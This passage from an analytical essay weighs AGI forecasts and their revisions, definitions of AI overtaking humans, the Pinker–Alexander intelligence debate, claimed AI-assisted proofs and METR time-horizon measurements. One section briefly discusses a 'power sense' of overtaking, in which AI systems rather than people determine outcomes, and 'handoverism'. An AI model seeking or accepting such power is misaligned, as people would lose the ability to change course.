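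The dates then moved earlier again in April 2026, when Kokotajlo and colleagues brought their medians for TED-AI forward to about a year and a half sooner. That same month, Observer told its business readers that they had delayed their AGI forecast to between 2029 and 2032. In January, Isshiki (2026), in *AGIは2031年、ASIは2034年に来る？*, had told Japanese readers that the forecast had slipped by about four years from 2027. Its new dates were presumably the default results on the AI Futures Project's website, which then used Lifland's settings. Lifland's median had moved by four years, but from 2031 rather than 2027.

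In July 2025 Lifland moved his date later after correcting mistakes in the group's model and seeing evidence that AI tools could slow programmers down. In April 2026 the forecasters moved their dates earlier because of new measurements of AI's "time horizon", the length of task, measured by how long it takes a skilled human, that AI can complete at a given success rate. Kokotajlo lowered his estimate of the time horizon's doubling time from 5.5 months to 4 months.

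Some of the reasons were more subjective. Kokotajlo had assumed that an Automated Coder would need to complete tasks about three years long with an 80% success rate. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 impressed him so much that he reduced this to one year. Cutting the required task length to a third eliminates about 1.6 doublings, which at four months each brings the date forward by roughly six months. However, none of his measurements directly showed that one year was enough.

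The meaning of the forecasts also changed. Until August 2026, some of the group assumed they were predicting what would actually happen, and others what would happen without a deliberate slowdown, according to the *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*. The group then settled on the second, so the dates before and after August aren't perfectly comparable.

A forecaster who can tell that her next revision will be later should move the date now. Years of repeated delays would therefore be a sign of bias, but forecasts since 2018 have moved both earlier and later. A fairer criticism is that the dates are unstable. When one report moves Lifland's median by about three years, neither the old date nor the new one deserves much confidence to the nearest year.

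The instability of these forecasts matters less for the question of whether AI will overtake humans before 2050. Every median Lifland has given for AGI since January 2024 has been 2038 or earlier, and every one Kokotajlo has given since late 2020 has been 2030 or earlier. Both men's medians were well before 2050 when people accused them of backing down.

### If the dates slip

Many AI risk advocates say their case never depended on AI being likely to overtake humans soon. They therefore reject the common view that their whole case will have failed if this has not happened by, say, 2030. They argue that if there is even a 1% chance that someone builds superintelligence within ten years, and nobody can be confident that people would survive it, governments should already be taking precautions, just as people buy fire insurance without expecting a fire.

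That argument only works if the chance is more than a made-up number. Suppose there is a 25% chance of superintelligence within a century. Spread evenly, that is 2.5% per decade. A sceptic who thinks the early decades are less likely could divide this by five, leaving 0.5% for the next ten years. Large companies are also spending enormous sums trying to build superintelligence, which isn't true of most imagined catastrophes.

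Sceptics reply that the 25% is itself a guess, and that someone who predicts a 2% chance can claim to have been right whatever happens. They also say that today's systems may be a poor guide to the technology that matters, in which case early safety research might be wasted. More importantly, they argue that a small chance can justify modest precautions without justifying a moratorium on developing more capable AI.

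The size of the demand matters. Suppose, for illustration, that there is a 1% chance of superintelligence within a decade, and a 10% chance that it would then kill all 8 billion people. The expected loss is 8 million lives. Safety research that cut the risk by a tenth would save 800,000 lives on average, which would justify spending a lot of money.

If the chance of superintelligence is 1%, a ten-year moratorium that removed the whole risk would save 8 million lives on average. But if AI would otherwise save a million lives a year through better medicine, the moratorium would also result in 10 million more deaths. If the chance is 30%, the moratorium would save 240 million lives on average, so it looks easily worth it. Both estimates assume that the moratorium removes the danger. One that only delayed it would save far fewer lives.

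The result also depends on whose lives are counted. Someone who includes everyone who might live in future centuries will put the loss far above 8 billion lives, and may favour a moratorium even at a 1% probability. Critics distrust this reasoning because a large enough imagined loss can justify a moratorium at any probability above zero. But for people who count mainly those alive today, the dates matter to the case for a moratorium.

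Lifland and colleagues wrote that if a Superhuman AI Researcher is coming in 2027, it is incredibly urgent to pause development or slow it substantially. If 2027 and 2028 pass without one, that argument for an immediate pause will be much weaker, but the argument for research and monitoring will be almost as strong. Mowshowitz advises preparing for both outcomes. He considers a plan bad if it assumes that superintelligence won't arrive in 2027 or has no fallback in case it takes longer.

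Some people support a pause for reasons that have little to do with dates. Stephen Casper, an incoming professor of public policy at Harvard, supports one although he is relatively unworried about extinction. Shapira says in *This Harvard Prof Says AI Alignment Will BACKFIRE* that Casper is "anti-timelines" and mainly fears that a handful of companies will hold extremely powerful AI and leave the public enfeebled. Dean Ball, a former White House staffer, thinks superintelligence will very likely arrive in under twenty years, but he told the interviewer Robert Wiblin that democratic government is "sort of meant to be reactive".

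### How well the earlier forecasts did

The best evidence in the forecasters' favour is *What 2026 Looks Like*, a blog post that Kokotajlo wrote in 2021, more than a year before ChatGPT. It predicted how AI would develop over the next five years. In 2025, Alexander thought a reader who missed the publication date could have taken it for a "somewhat garbled but basically reasonable" history.

In Astral Codex Ten, Alexander lists three of Kokotajlo's mistakes. Kokotajlo expected American restrictions on chip exports to China in mid-2024 and AI that could beat people at the board game Diplomacy in 2025, but both came in late 2022. He also expected a rise in AI-generated propaganda that did not happen. Two of the three mistakes were dates that were too late, which counts against the view that he always exaggerates the speed of progress.

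It is still only one forecast, and Alexander is a friendly judge because he worked with Kokotajlo on *AI 2027*. People also remember this post partly because it turned out well, and other bloggers presumably made predictions in 2021 that nobody now rereads. The post stopped at 2026, so its success can't show that Kokotajlo is equally good at predicting AGI.

*AI 2027* contains more checkable predictions. In July 2025, *Agents lag behind AI 2027's schedule* (2025) found that AI agents were already behind, though only 13% of the time until the scenario's fully self-improving AI had passed. Early in 2026, AI Futures Project graded its own predictions for 2025 in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026) and concluded that progress on quantitative measures had been about 65% as fast as predicted. By the summer, its estimate was about 75%, within a range of 70% to 90%. At 75%, progress that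 the scenario predicted would take 12 months takes 16.

The range is wide because the result depends on which measures the authors include and how they combine them. Their lowest score was for how much AI speeds up the writing of AI software, mostly because they had revised their estimate of how large the effect was to begin with, according to a reply on the blog Second Thoughts. Revenue, which is easier to check, was ahead of the scenario. In November Lifland and colleagues calculated that the speed-up from AI was also five months ahead of the scenario. This reverses the earlier result, but it relies on METR's estimate for one company, and OpenAI found only a small speed-up on a similar measure.

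In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Ramez Naam argues that the scenario and METR's tests exaggerate what AI can do in real work. Using data from inside OpenAI, he finds that the length of research tasks AI could complete with 80% success grew far more slowly between June and October 2026 than the scenario implied. If he is right, grading based on tests will be too generous. He also says the forecasters have been "stunningly accurate" in many cases.

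The scenario's political predictions were less accurate. The *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* reports that, contrary to the scenario, the Chinese government had apparently not merged the country's AI projects by the middle of 2026, and the leading American companies were less secure than predicted. The biggest error was about how much the public would care about AI, though the update questions whether the survey chosen to measure this was a bad one. The predictions were much more accurate on the automation of coding in early 2026 and on the gap between Chinese and American models, which was about four months instead of the predicted six.

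The harshest verdict on the advocates' record comes from the writer Casey Mock, who says their forecasts have been wrong "nearly without exception". Marcus's *How AGI-is-nigh doomers own-goaled humanity* quotes him with approval. Mock mainly complains that the advocates treat politics as predictable and did not foresee how impulsive or hostile officials would behave. Their failed predictions about China, the public and propaganda give him some support, but his verdict is plainly false for their predictions about the technology.

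Marcus's forecasts from 2025 have a mixed record too. He thought there was little chance of reliable agents that could truly advance AI research by the end of that year. The authors' low score for AI's help with research suggests he was largely right. But he also expected such agents to remain in a "just a demo" phase for years. By early February 2026, nine months after its release, Anthropic's coding agent was earning money at a rate of more than $2.5 billion a year.

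He also tried to show how unlikely the scenario was by giving each of eight steps a 5% chance and multiplying them, which gives about 4 in 100 billion. That is a fair warning about the complete story, which ends with bioengineered, human-like pets in place of people. But he assumes that the steps are independent, when success at one would make several others more likely. The result also has little bearing on when AI will overtake humans, since that could happen without most of the story.

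None of these successes or failures tests a forecast of AGI itself, since even the earliest forecast dates have yet to pass. Marcus rejects timelines of two or three years but does not claim that AGI is far away. He wrote in 2025 that he could not promise it was more than ten years away, and he later argued that even 10 to 20 years would not be long to prepare.

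## What would count as overtaking humans?

"Smarter than humans" means very little until somebody specifies the tasks and the humans. A pocket calculator beats everyone alive at arithmetic, but nobody thinks calculators have overtaken humanity. AI Myths' *Superintelligence is coming soon*, a web page that tries to debunk popular claims about AI, points out that if "superintelligent" only means exceeding human performance, a dog qualifies at catching drug smugglers. Bostrom's definition of superintelligence excludes calculators because it covers a very wide range of abilities, but two people could still disagree about whether a particular AI in 2049 had a wide enough range.

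### Four senses of overtaking

In the task sense, AI overtakes humans when it beats the best people at a well-defined task, such as playing chess. The claim is meaningful as long as the task has a scoring rule. Once AI has overtaken people at a task, the machine is the better choice for anyone who only wants the best result, and experts can no longer check its work just by comparing it with their own. We can't infer from this what will happen to jobs, since people still earn a living at chess long after computers became unbeatable. It would be easy to check in 2049 whether AI had overtaken people at a task. Contest organisers would write new problems, so that no system could have trained on them, and give the machine and the best available people the same time to solve them.

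AI overtakes humans in the desk-work sense when it does practically all the work people can do at a computer at least as well as human experts. This covers whole jobs, including the dull or awkward parts that contests don't test. Until then, employers will still need people for the parts AI does less well, though possibly far fewer of them.

A sensible threshold for "practically all" is 99% of fully remote jobs, the figure used in the 2023 forecasts that Ord compared. In 2049 an auditor could draw 300 of these jobs at random and have AI do each one for six months, while a human expert working without AI did the same job from the same files and instructions. Judges would compare the results without knowing which was which. If AI fell short in 1% of all remote jobs, a random sample of 300 would include none of those jobs only about 5% of the time (0.99³⁰⁰ ≈ 0.05). If AI did at least as well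 as the experts in all 300, that would therefore be good evidence that it had met the threshold. At $100,000 a year each, the experts would cost $15 million for the six months, which a government could easily afford.

The all-work sense adds physical work and cost. AI overtakes humans in this sense when AI and robots can do every job better and more cheaply than people. Only then could an economy run without human workers, apart from those whom customers want because they are human, such as priests and footballers. To check, customers who wanted a house rewired or an elderly parent looked after at home could invite bids from firms with human staff and firms with none, and compare price and quality. If people still did even one ordinary kind of job better or more cheaply, AI would not have overtaken humans in this sense.

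AI overtakes humans in the power sense when AI systems, rather than people, largely determine what happens in the world. After that, people can't count on being able to change course by deciding to, as they still can if AI overtakes them only in other senses.

Great ability doesn't automatically bring power. In 2015, Bostrom said that people have power over other animals because of their intelligence, so the fate of gorillas depends on what humans do, and that more intelligent machines could be very powerful relative to people. *The Gorilla Is Not an Argument*, an essay in the newsletter Notes from the Circus, replies that someone has to identify what the machine can accomplish and explain how this becomes power over people who may resist. *The mistake of conflating intelligence and power*, an essay on Dwarkesh Patel's website, notes that physicists don't run the world and argues that a president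 is powerful because hundreds of millions of people accept the government's authority. Commenters answered that intelligence can still contribute strongly to power even if charisma and ambition matter too, and that an AI able to copy itself is already a collective.

People could also give AI power without a struggle. In *AI #197*, an issue of his newsletter, Mowshowitz describes a dispute in late 2026 over "handoverism", the idea of handing the future to AI. He opposes it, but expects very strong forces to push towards it once superintelligence exists. AI could therefore gain power before it could do all work, and pay people to do whatever robots couldn't. The reverse could happen if a few owners kept control of machines that did all the work.

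The power sense would be the hardest to check. An investigator in 2049 could count how often ministers, generals and fund managers rejected a machine's recommendation, but a low figure might only mean that the advice was good. The investigator would learn more by finding cases in which people strongly objected and checking whether they got their way.

### Where the published definitions fall

OpenAI's charter defines AGI as highly autonomous systems that "outperform humans at most economically valuable ..." "Most" could mean just over half, so a system could qualify while failing at two-fifths of paid work, which is well short of the desk-work sense. But the charter doesn't exclude physical work, so on a strict reading AGI might need robots. *Intelligence Is Not a Quantity*, also in Notes from the Circus, describes a second definition in OpenAI's 2023 agreement with Microsoft. According to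 documents reported by The Information, AGI would be achieved under the agreement only when OpenAI's systems could generate about $100 billion in profits. The essay's objection is that economic value changes with demand even when the machine stays the same. That seems right, since a company could reach the figure with a mediocre product if a billion people bought it.

Google DeepMind's *Levels of AGI* (2023), by Morris, Sohl-Dickstein, Fiedel and colleagues, classifies AI systems by breadth and performance instead of setting a single threshold. A system is either narrow or general, and a general system can do a wide range of non-physical tasks, including learning new skills. Performance runs from "emerging", about as good as an unskilled person, through the 50th, 90th and 99th percentiles of skilled adults, to "superhuman", better than everyone. A chess program is superhuman but narrow, so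 it meets only the task sense of overtaking humans. A general system meets the desk-work sense at roughly the 90th percentile.

*A Definition of AGI* (2025), by Hendrycks and colleagues, uses a lower standard: the cognitive versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult. It divides cognition into ten abilities, such as reasoning, mathematics and storing long-term memories, and gives each 10% of the total score. Most well-educated adults can't do the work of a tax lawyer or a structural engineer, so a system could score 100% and still be far from overtaking humans in the desk-work sense. Scores just below 100% can also be misleading, because an AI that couldn't store any new memories could get 90%, and few employers would keep a worker with that limitation.

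The research project AI Impacts surveys AI researchers about two milestones, both in the all-work sense. High-level machine intelligence (HLMI) arrives when "unaided machines can accomplish every task better and more cheaply than human workers" (quoted in Hadshar, *What do XPT forecasts tell us about AI timelines?*). Full automation of labour arrives when machines could do the same for every occupation. Since occupations consist of tasks, the two should arrive at about the same time, yet the researchers' median dates are 69 years apart.

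Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) write in *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a report for the research organisation RAND, that full automation requires economic deployment as well as capability. That would help explain the gap, but it looks like a mistake, because survey respondents were told to consider feasibility, not adoption. Language models drafted most of the report, according to its introduction, though researchers checked and revised the text.

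The Forecasting Research Institute, which runs forecasting tournaments and expert panels, uses a definition much closer to the desk-work sense, requiring AI to be better than the 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation. "Every" makes this stricter than "practically all", because AI would not meet the definition if it fell short in even one occupation.

Metaculus, a website where the public makes forecasts, defines its AI milestones by lists of tests. For its "weakly general" AI question, a single system has to pass a fairly easy Turing test, in which a judge tries to tell from conversation whether it is a machine. It must also work out what ambiguous pronouns refer to, reach the 75th percentile of students on a school mathematics exam, and learn the Atari game Montezuma's Revenge within 100 hours of play. The harder question, about the first "general AI system",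 requires a two-hour Turing test with judges who are trying to expose the machine. The system also needs high scores on exams in many subjects and on programming problems, and must assemble a complicated model car from written instructions.

These combinations of tests are demanding, but a system could pass them all and still be unable to hold down a job. Forecasters appear to recognise the difference. Hadshar reports that in a 2022 tournament, "superforecasters" (people with a record of accurate predictions) gave a median date of 2060 for AI passing a similar list of tests. Asked separately about cheap AI that could fully replace human labour, or transform the world as profoundly, they gave it only a 13% chance by 2070.

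The AI Futures Project's milestones concern desk work. Lifland and colleagues measure a Superhuman AI Researcher (SAR) against "a team of the best human researchers in the world with no AIs", but that milestone covers only one occupation. TED-AI fits the desk-work sense of overtaking humans, with an especially high standard, because it must beat top experts at virtually all mental tasks.

| Definition | Human comparison | Does physical work count? | Nearest sense |
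|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's charter | "Humans" | Not excluded | Between task and desk-work |
| *Levels of AGI*, general systems | From unskilled people to everyone | No | Desk-work, from about the 90th percentile |
| *A Definition of AGI* | A well-educated adult | No | Below desk-work |
| HLMI | Human workers | Yes | All-work |
| Full automation of labour | Human workers | Yes | All-work |
| Forecasting Research Institute | 90th-percentile professional | No | Desk-work |
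| Metaculus, weakly general | Fixed tests | No | A bundle of tasks |
| Metaculus, general | Fixed tests | One assembly task | A bundle of tasks |
| SAR | Best researchers, without AI | No | Desk-work in one occupation |
| TED-AI | Top experts | No | Desk-work |

### Details that change the answer

Suppose that in 2035 an AI keeps accounts better than 70% of accountants. It has overtaken the average accountant, but it falls short of the Forecasting Research Institute's standard and is far behind the best accountants. The choice of comparison matters even more across all desk work. Nobody is the best at everything, so an AI that beats the top expert in each field has beaten thousands of people, each in their own specialty. That is far harder than having broader knowledge than any one person, which chatbots have arguably had for years.

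The term "AI" is similarly ambiguous, because it can mean a single system or all systems together. If one program does law, another medicine and another engineering, AI as a whole might meet the desk-work sense although no single system does. This should count only if nobody has to choose the right program and carry work from one to another, because that is also desk work.

Cost matters in the all-work sense but not in the desk-work sense. If AI could do any desk job to an expert's standard for $500 an hour, it would have overtaken humans in the desk-work sense, but most office workers would keep their jobs.

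How much reliability matters depends on the job. An employee who quietly botched one assignment in five would soon be out of work, but a chemist who was right about one new drug in five would be very successful. This is a reason for caution about time horizons measured at 50% or 80% success, since those thresholds may be lenient for payroll work and strict for research.

Capability also differs from use, and Sarma and colleagues separate both from the wider effects on society. *What will more intelligence actually do for us?*, an essay on the blog Noahpinion, says that AGI or superintelligence "is certainly here", citing AI's recent results in mathematics. It also says that people still commute, sit at computers and collect paychecks much as before. These can both be true, since the mathematics is evidence for the task sense while the unchanged office routines are evidence about use. Neither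 shows whether AI could do the rest of the office's work if employers let it, and the essay acknowledges that humans still do better at some mental tasks.

Finally, SAR and the desk-work sense both compare AI with people working without it. A harder test would compare AI alone with a person using AI. For some years after computers beat the world's best chess players, a good player with a computer could still beat a computer alone. While something similar is true in a job, it can be worth employing a person even though AI has overtaken every unaided expert.

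### Is intelligence a single quantity?

Steven Pinker, a cognitive psychologist at Harvard, objects to the view of intelligence behind much of this talk. In September 2026 Scott Alexander challenged him to a public debate on AI. In *An Open Letter to Scott Alexander*, Pinker (2026) declined because he thinks such debates are "a spectator sport, not an epistemic tool", and made his case in writing instead.

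In a passage that Alexander quotes, Pinker complains that people who predict doom treat intelligence as an amount of power, on a scale that runs from animals through dull humans, smart humans and AI to an all-knowing superintelligence. He thinks an intelligent system is a mechanism that is "good at solving some problems but not others". He adds that it can learn about the world only by observation and experiment, which limits what AI could achieve but doesn't affect what "overtaking" means. Aaronson (2022), in *Steven Pinker and I debate AI scaling!*, recalled an earlier disagreement between the two men about GPT-3, an early language model, in which Pinker was more impressed by its blunders and Alexander by its abilities.

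Alexander replied that his argument makes no dubious philosophical assumptions. He argued that GPT-6 is more intelligent than GPT-3 in any ordinary sense, that later models will be more intelligent still, and that nobody has a compelling reason why progress should stop just before human level. He also defended treating intelligence as a single quantity. People who do well on one kind of mental test tend to do well on others, and psychologists call the common factor *g*. According to Alexander, researchers have found similar patterns in rats, primates and birds. Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto found that one factor explained about 80% of the variance in AI models' benchmark scores.

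The 80% figure is weaker support than it looks. Among children aged five to fifteen, height and vocabulary rise together because both increase with age, even though they are different traits. Similarly, AI models differ greatly in the compute and data used to train them, and more of both improves nearly every score. That is a good reason to expect the next model to be better at most of what benchmarks measure. But we can't conclude from the figure that people and AI belong on one scale, because it comes from comparing AI models with each other.

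*Infinite midwit*, an essay on the blog Experimental History, adds that intelligence tests contain only problems with clear boundaries and checkable answers, so their data leave out problems such as how to live a good life. It compares the repeated discovery of *g* to looking under the same streetlight each time and finding the same patch of pavement.

*Intelligence Is Not a Quantity* makes a narrower complaint about Sam Altman's phrase "linearly increasing intelligence". The phrase only makes sense if equal steps on the scale are equal amounts, as with centimetres, and nobody has shown that they are. But Alexander doesn't need equal steps, because he can rank GPT-6 above GPT-2 without knowing how far above it is.

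His best argument comes from a 2017 parody by Garfinkel and colleagues, which argued that machines could never be larger than humans because size, like intelligence, isn't a single quantity. A snake may be many feet long but only a few inches tall, and a bubble has a large surface with almost nothing inside. Yet a cruise ship is longer, wider, taller and heavier than a person, so it is bigger no matter how much each measure counts.

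Similarly, AI overtakes humans in the desk-work sense if its work is at least as good as a human expert's in practically every job. Each comparison is within one job, so we don't need a common scale for skill at tax law and skill at animation.

"Practically every" requires a decision about how much each job counts. If AI falls short of humans in 5 jobs out of 100, and those 5 employ 30% of workers, then it matches humans in 95% of jobs, but those jobs employ only 70% of workers. Counting by workers is better if the concern is employment. Neither method requires a view about intelligence.

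So even if Pinker is entirely right about intelligence, AI could still overtake people in the desk-work sense. But his objection does matter for forecasting, because if abilities are fairly separate, rapid progress in mathematics doesn't guarantee progress in managing staff, and a forecaster has to look at each kind of work. Alexander admits that AI is much better at some things than others, but he expects continued improvement to lift even its weakest abilities above human level. The correlations among existing models support him only for abilities that have been measured.

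On 23 November Pinker (2026), in *Will We All Go Together When We Go?*, replied at length, opening with the *AI 2027* ending in which AI kills nearly everyone. Robbins (2026), in *Ayn Rand Scores the Alexander-Pinker Brawl*, a satirical verdict in Rand's voice, credits Pinker for calling intelligence "a mechanism, not an elixir". That is a fair reply to anyone who thinks enough intelligence would make a machine capable of anything. But it doesn't deal with the cruise ship, since a collection of mechanisms could outdo people in one job after another until hardly any jobs were left. Robbins also asks Alexander, "Smarter at what?", and for the desk-work sense of overtaking humans, the answer is a long list of jobs.

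Pinker's objection is stronger against the power sense of overtaking, because people often do assume that a much smarter AI would be in charge. By Robbins's account, Pinker regards AI's reliance on humans for chips and electricity as a safeguard, while Alexander believes people will hand over the power. They disagree mainly about what people would do, so a better measure of intelligence wouldn't settle the question.

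### A theorem-prover that can't run an office

In November 2026, Mowshowitz's *AI #196* reported that Anthropic's Claude and the mathematician Levent Alpoge had proved the Riemann Hypothesis, a conjecture about prime numbers open since 1859. The proof ran to 17.4 million lines of Lean, a programming language that lets software check every step, and Anthropic then used Claude to cut it to 76,000. A system might be able to prove such theorems alone even though nobody could trust it to run a ten-person office for a month, where it would have to pay suppliers, handle payroll, remember what it promised a customer three weeks ago and notice that an invoice is fake.

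This combination is plausible because the system can attempt a proof many times, but an office manager can't repeat the month and keep the best result. If the system has a 1% chance of finding a proof on each try, 500 independent attempts give it a better than 99% chance of finding at least one, and the checking software discards the failures. Suppose the month involves 400 decisions and the system gets each one right 99.5% of the time. Its chance of making no mistakes is 0.995⁴⁰⁰, or about 13%. Human managers make mistakes too, so the comparison depends on how serious the mistakes are and whether the manager notices them in time.

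The imagined system overtakes humans in the task sense, because it beats the best people at proving theorems. Claude's proof is a less clear case, since Alpoge also worked on it and the newsletter didn't specify how much each contributed.

The system almost certainly fails the desk-work sense, because a system that loses track of its commitments over a month, or pays fake invoices, would have the same trouble in a great many jobs. If running an office were its only weakness, it could still pass, since "practically all" allows for a rare exception. Because it fails the desk-work sense, it also fails the all-work sense. Whether it meets the power sense depends on how much authority people give it, which they might do even if it is unreliable, as they have with unreliable managers before.

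Most of the published definitions exclude it too. *Levels of AGI* would class it as superhuman but narrow, and it would fall short of HLMI, the Forecasting Research Institute's standard and TED-AI. Metaculus's weakly general question is easier to satisfy, because none of its tests involves a month of unsupervised work. The system might also meet SAR if its talent carried over from mathematics to AI research, where a company can often check an idea by running an experiment. The company might then prefer it to the world's best human researchers but still need a person to run the office.

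## Where has AI already passed human performance?

At the end of 2026, the best AI systems are better than nearly everyone at solving problems whose answers a computer can check, but they are still unreliable at ordinary office work. Test scores make them look far more capable than records of real work do, so it matters how people measured each result.

### Two tests that AI used to fail

FrontierMath is a set of original mathematics problems that Epoch AI collected from professional mathematicians. Each problem has one definite answer, such as a very large number, that is almost impossible to guess but that a program can check quickly. The hardest group, Tier 4, is close to research level. Bengio, Clare and Prunkl (2025) wrote in *AI is advancing far faster than our annual report can track* that the problems take experts hours or days, and that the best systems went from solving about 10%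 of them in January 2025 to about 25% in October.

When Epoch launched Tier 4 of FrontierMath in July 2025, the best system solved about 5% of its 50 problems. In September 2026, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6%. The two scores aren't strictly comparable, because Epoch had found mistakes in many FrontierMath problems and replaced the original set with a corrected set of 43. The mistakes probably lowered the early scores, since no system can match a wrong official answer. But even if mistakes had made half of the original problems unsolvable, the best system would still have solved only about 10% of the rest.

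The comparison with humans is inexact. Tier 4 draws on so many branches of mathematics that probably no single mathematician could solve most of it in a reasonable time, and in that respect Astra has beaten a standard that no person meets. But whoever wrote each problem already knew how to solve it, whereas researchers work on problems without knowing whether a solution exists.

ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark from the ARC Prize Foundation, consists of small games on a coloured grid. People find them fairly easy and can solve every one. An AI system gets no instructions, so it has to try moves to find out what the controls do, what counts as winning and how to win. It scores better if it needs few moves compared with ordinary people, not experts.

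The best AI score was 0.5% when the test came out in March 2026. In September, GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% on the standard harness, the software that connects a model to the games. It scored 99.9% with a different harness that used OpenAI's own features for managing the model's memory. The 62.7% score is fairer for comparing companies because they all use the same harness. The 99.9% score arguably matters more for comparing AI with people, since anyone who wanted good results would use the better memory features. That score would matter less if the features helped only with games like these.

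Progress can differ between fields. In *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*, Jaeho Lee compares models on two versions of Epoch's capability index, one covering only mathematics and the other only software. Astra set a record of 170 in mathematics but scored 164 in software, behind Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 at 167.

### The proofs of autumn 2026

FrontierMath only requires answers. In the autumn of 2026, AI companies announced proofs, which are harder, of famous conjectures that nobody had been able to prove. Two of them are among the seven Millennium Prize Problems, for which the Clay Mathematics Institute offers $1 million each.

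OpenAI went first, in September, with a proof about the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids move. Williams calls it a computer-checked proof that appears to have solved the problem. In November, according to HeadTopics' *Anthropic researcher says Claude AI produced a proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*, mathematicians still thought the proof appeared correct but had not fully vetted it. It is also unclear how much of the credit belongs to people, and a computer check can't settle that. Levent Alpöge, the Anthropic mathematician, had worked on related fluid problems with Tristan Buckmaster of New York University, and a dispute over credit followed in which OpenAI denied wrongdoing.

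The evidence for the Riemann Hypothesis is better. The hypothesis states exactly where the zeta function, a formula closely connected to the prime numbers, equals zero. If true, it limits how irregular the primes can be. Freedom Bunker's *Did Claude Just Solve Math’s Most Famous Problem?* (2026) gives the example of a standard formula that predicts about 37.6 billion primes among the first trillion whole numbers and is off by only 38,262. The hypothesis would guarantee a limit on that error, even for numbers far too large to check by counting.

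On 20 November Alpöge published a four-page note and, instead of a paper, an enormous archive of code in Lean, a proof-checking language. International Business Times' *Anthropic Mathematician Claims Claude Helped Prove Riemann Hypothesis* explained that day that experts still had to confirm that the code stated the right theorem and didn't rely on hidden assumptions. If either check failed, Claude might have proved an easier statement labelled as the Riemann hypothesis.

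Within a day, on 21 November, the Lean FRO and the Mathlib Initiative, two organisations that support Lean and its main library of mathematics, certified both the statement and the proof. According to International Business Times' *Claude-Assisted Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), two independent tools confirmed that Alpöge's theorem matched the library's statement of the hypothesis, and separate programs then rechecked the proof. The certificate covers the classical hypothesis. Alpöge also claims to have proved a much broader version.

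Mathematicians have mostly accepted the claimed AI proof of the Riemann hypothesis without understanding it. Engadget's *Anthropic employee claims to have proven the most famous math problem* reported that the Oxford mathematician James Maynard had put his confidence at "98 or 99 percent". He later said he was "super excited" but found it slightly unsatisfying that the proof came from AI, and that no human yet fully understands it. HeadTopics' *Anthropic Staffer Claims AI Solved Riemann Hypothesis* quoted Alex Kontorovich of Rutgers University, who called the software extraordinarily pickier than human reviewers but still wanted to go through the logic himself. The Clay Institute has not decided whether to award its prize. Its rules require publication, general acceptance and a wait of at least two years, so the lack of a prize is little evidence that the proof is wrong.

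Alpöge says he had been planning an approach to the problem since he was a student, and that he steered the work towards the right setting. Claude then supplied the step he expects to astonish mathematicians, a very long chain of operations called theta lifts. The chain replaces an ingredient that is available in a simpler, analogous problem but is hard to find for the whole numbers. The work took about six weeks. Alpöge wrote that Claude "far outpaced" him near the end, and he admits he hasn't yet mastered all the mathematics involved.

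Nobody outside Anthropic can confirm that division of labour. Alpöge used an internal version of Claude and announced the proof a day after Anthropic's shares began trading. He called the timing "horrible" and said the cynical view of it was false. The Lean check rules out an invalid proof, but Alpöge's account could still give Claude too much credit. However, a mathematician who had proved the Riemann Hypothesis himself would have strong reasons to claim the credit.

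Alpöge and Claude took only weeks to write the Lean code. According to the blog Computational Complexity (2026), earlier efforts to put major proofs into Lean needed teams of volunteers, even when the prominent mathematician Terence Tao led them.

Claude and the mathematician Alpöge have together done what no mathematician had managed alone. Alpöge chose the problem and the general approach, and the result doesn't yet prove that Claude would beat the best mathematicians working by itself. But few people could still claim that AI only repeats mathematics it has read.

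### How METR gets a time horizon

Employers learn very little from an AI's percentage score on a mathematics test. METR created its time horizon to express AI ability in a more familiar unit, the length of the job.

METR's researchers start with a collection of tasks, mostly in software. The original study combined three sets of tasks to cover a wide range of difficulty, according to Second Thoughts' *Finally, A Way to Measure AI Progress; Everyone's Misreading It*. The shortest tasks took a software developer between 1 and 30 seconds, and the longest were open-ended research problems that most experts could make progress on in eight hours. One of the harder tasks, with a 3,000-word specification, is to write code that matches payments in different currencies and time zones without counting any twice.

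METR then pays skilled people to do the tasks, with bonuses for speed or success. According to the blog emptysqua.re, METR ignores the people who fail and takes the geometric mean of the other times. If two people succeed, one in one hour and the other in four, the task counts as a two-hour task (√(1 × 4) = 2). Using the geometric mean stops one very slow person from dominating the figure.

Next, the AI attempts the same tasks, and METR records how often it succeeds on each. Success generally becomes rarer as the human time increases, so the researchers can fit a smooth curve to the results. One way to write it is

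*p* = 1 / (1 + (*t*/*h*)ᵇ)

where *p* is the chance of success on a task that takes a person time *t*, and *b* sets how quickly success falls off. When *t* equals *h*, the chance is exactly a half, so *h* is the 50% time horizon. The AI itself may need far less time than *h*, or more, since the horizon only measures the human's working time.

The table gives METR's estimates for some leading models.

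| Model | Released | 50% time horizon | Range of uncertainty |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 2019 | 2 seconds | |
| GPT-3.5 | 2022 | 30 seconds | |
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 3.5 minutes | 1.6 to 6.9 minutes |
| o1 | December 2024 | 40 minutes | |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | 1 hour | 32 to 106 minutes |
| o3 | April 2025 | 2 hours | 74 to 201 minutes |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 3.6 hours | 2 to 8 hours |
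| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 5.3 hours | 2.8 to 12 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | 12 hours | 5 to 66 hours |
| Claude Mythos Preview | Spring 2026 | Roughly 16 hours | Very noisy |

Most of the figures with ranges come from METR (2026), which introduced a larger set of tasks in January. The figures for GPT-3.5, o1 and Opus 4.6 come from Timothy B. Lee's *Why it’s getting harder to measure AI performance* (2026), and the last figure comes from *AI can do the work. Companies still aren't sure they trust it*, published by Faster, Please! A correction in March lowered recent values by up to a fifth, so the January figures for the newest models are slightly too high.

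METR estimated in January that the horizon had doubled about every seven months since 2019, but every 89 days since 2024. Williams infers from METR's 20 November update on public models that it has doubled every three to four months since 2024, which is consistent with the faster trend. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, also warn that those capabilities are getting harder to measure.

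### Reliability and the shortage of long tasks

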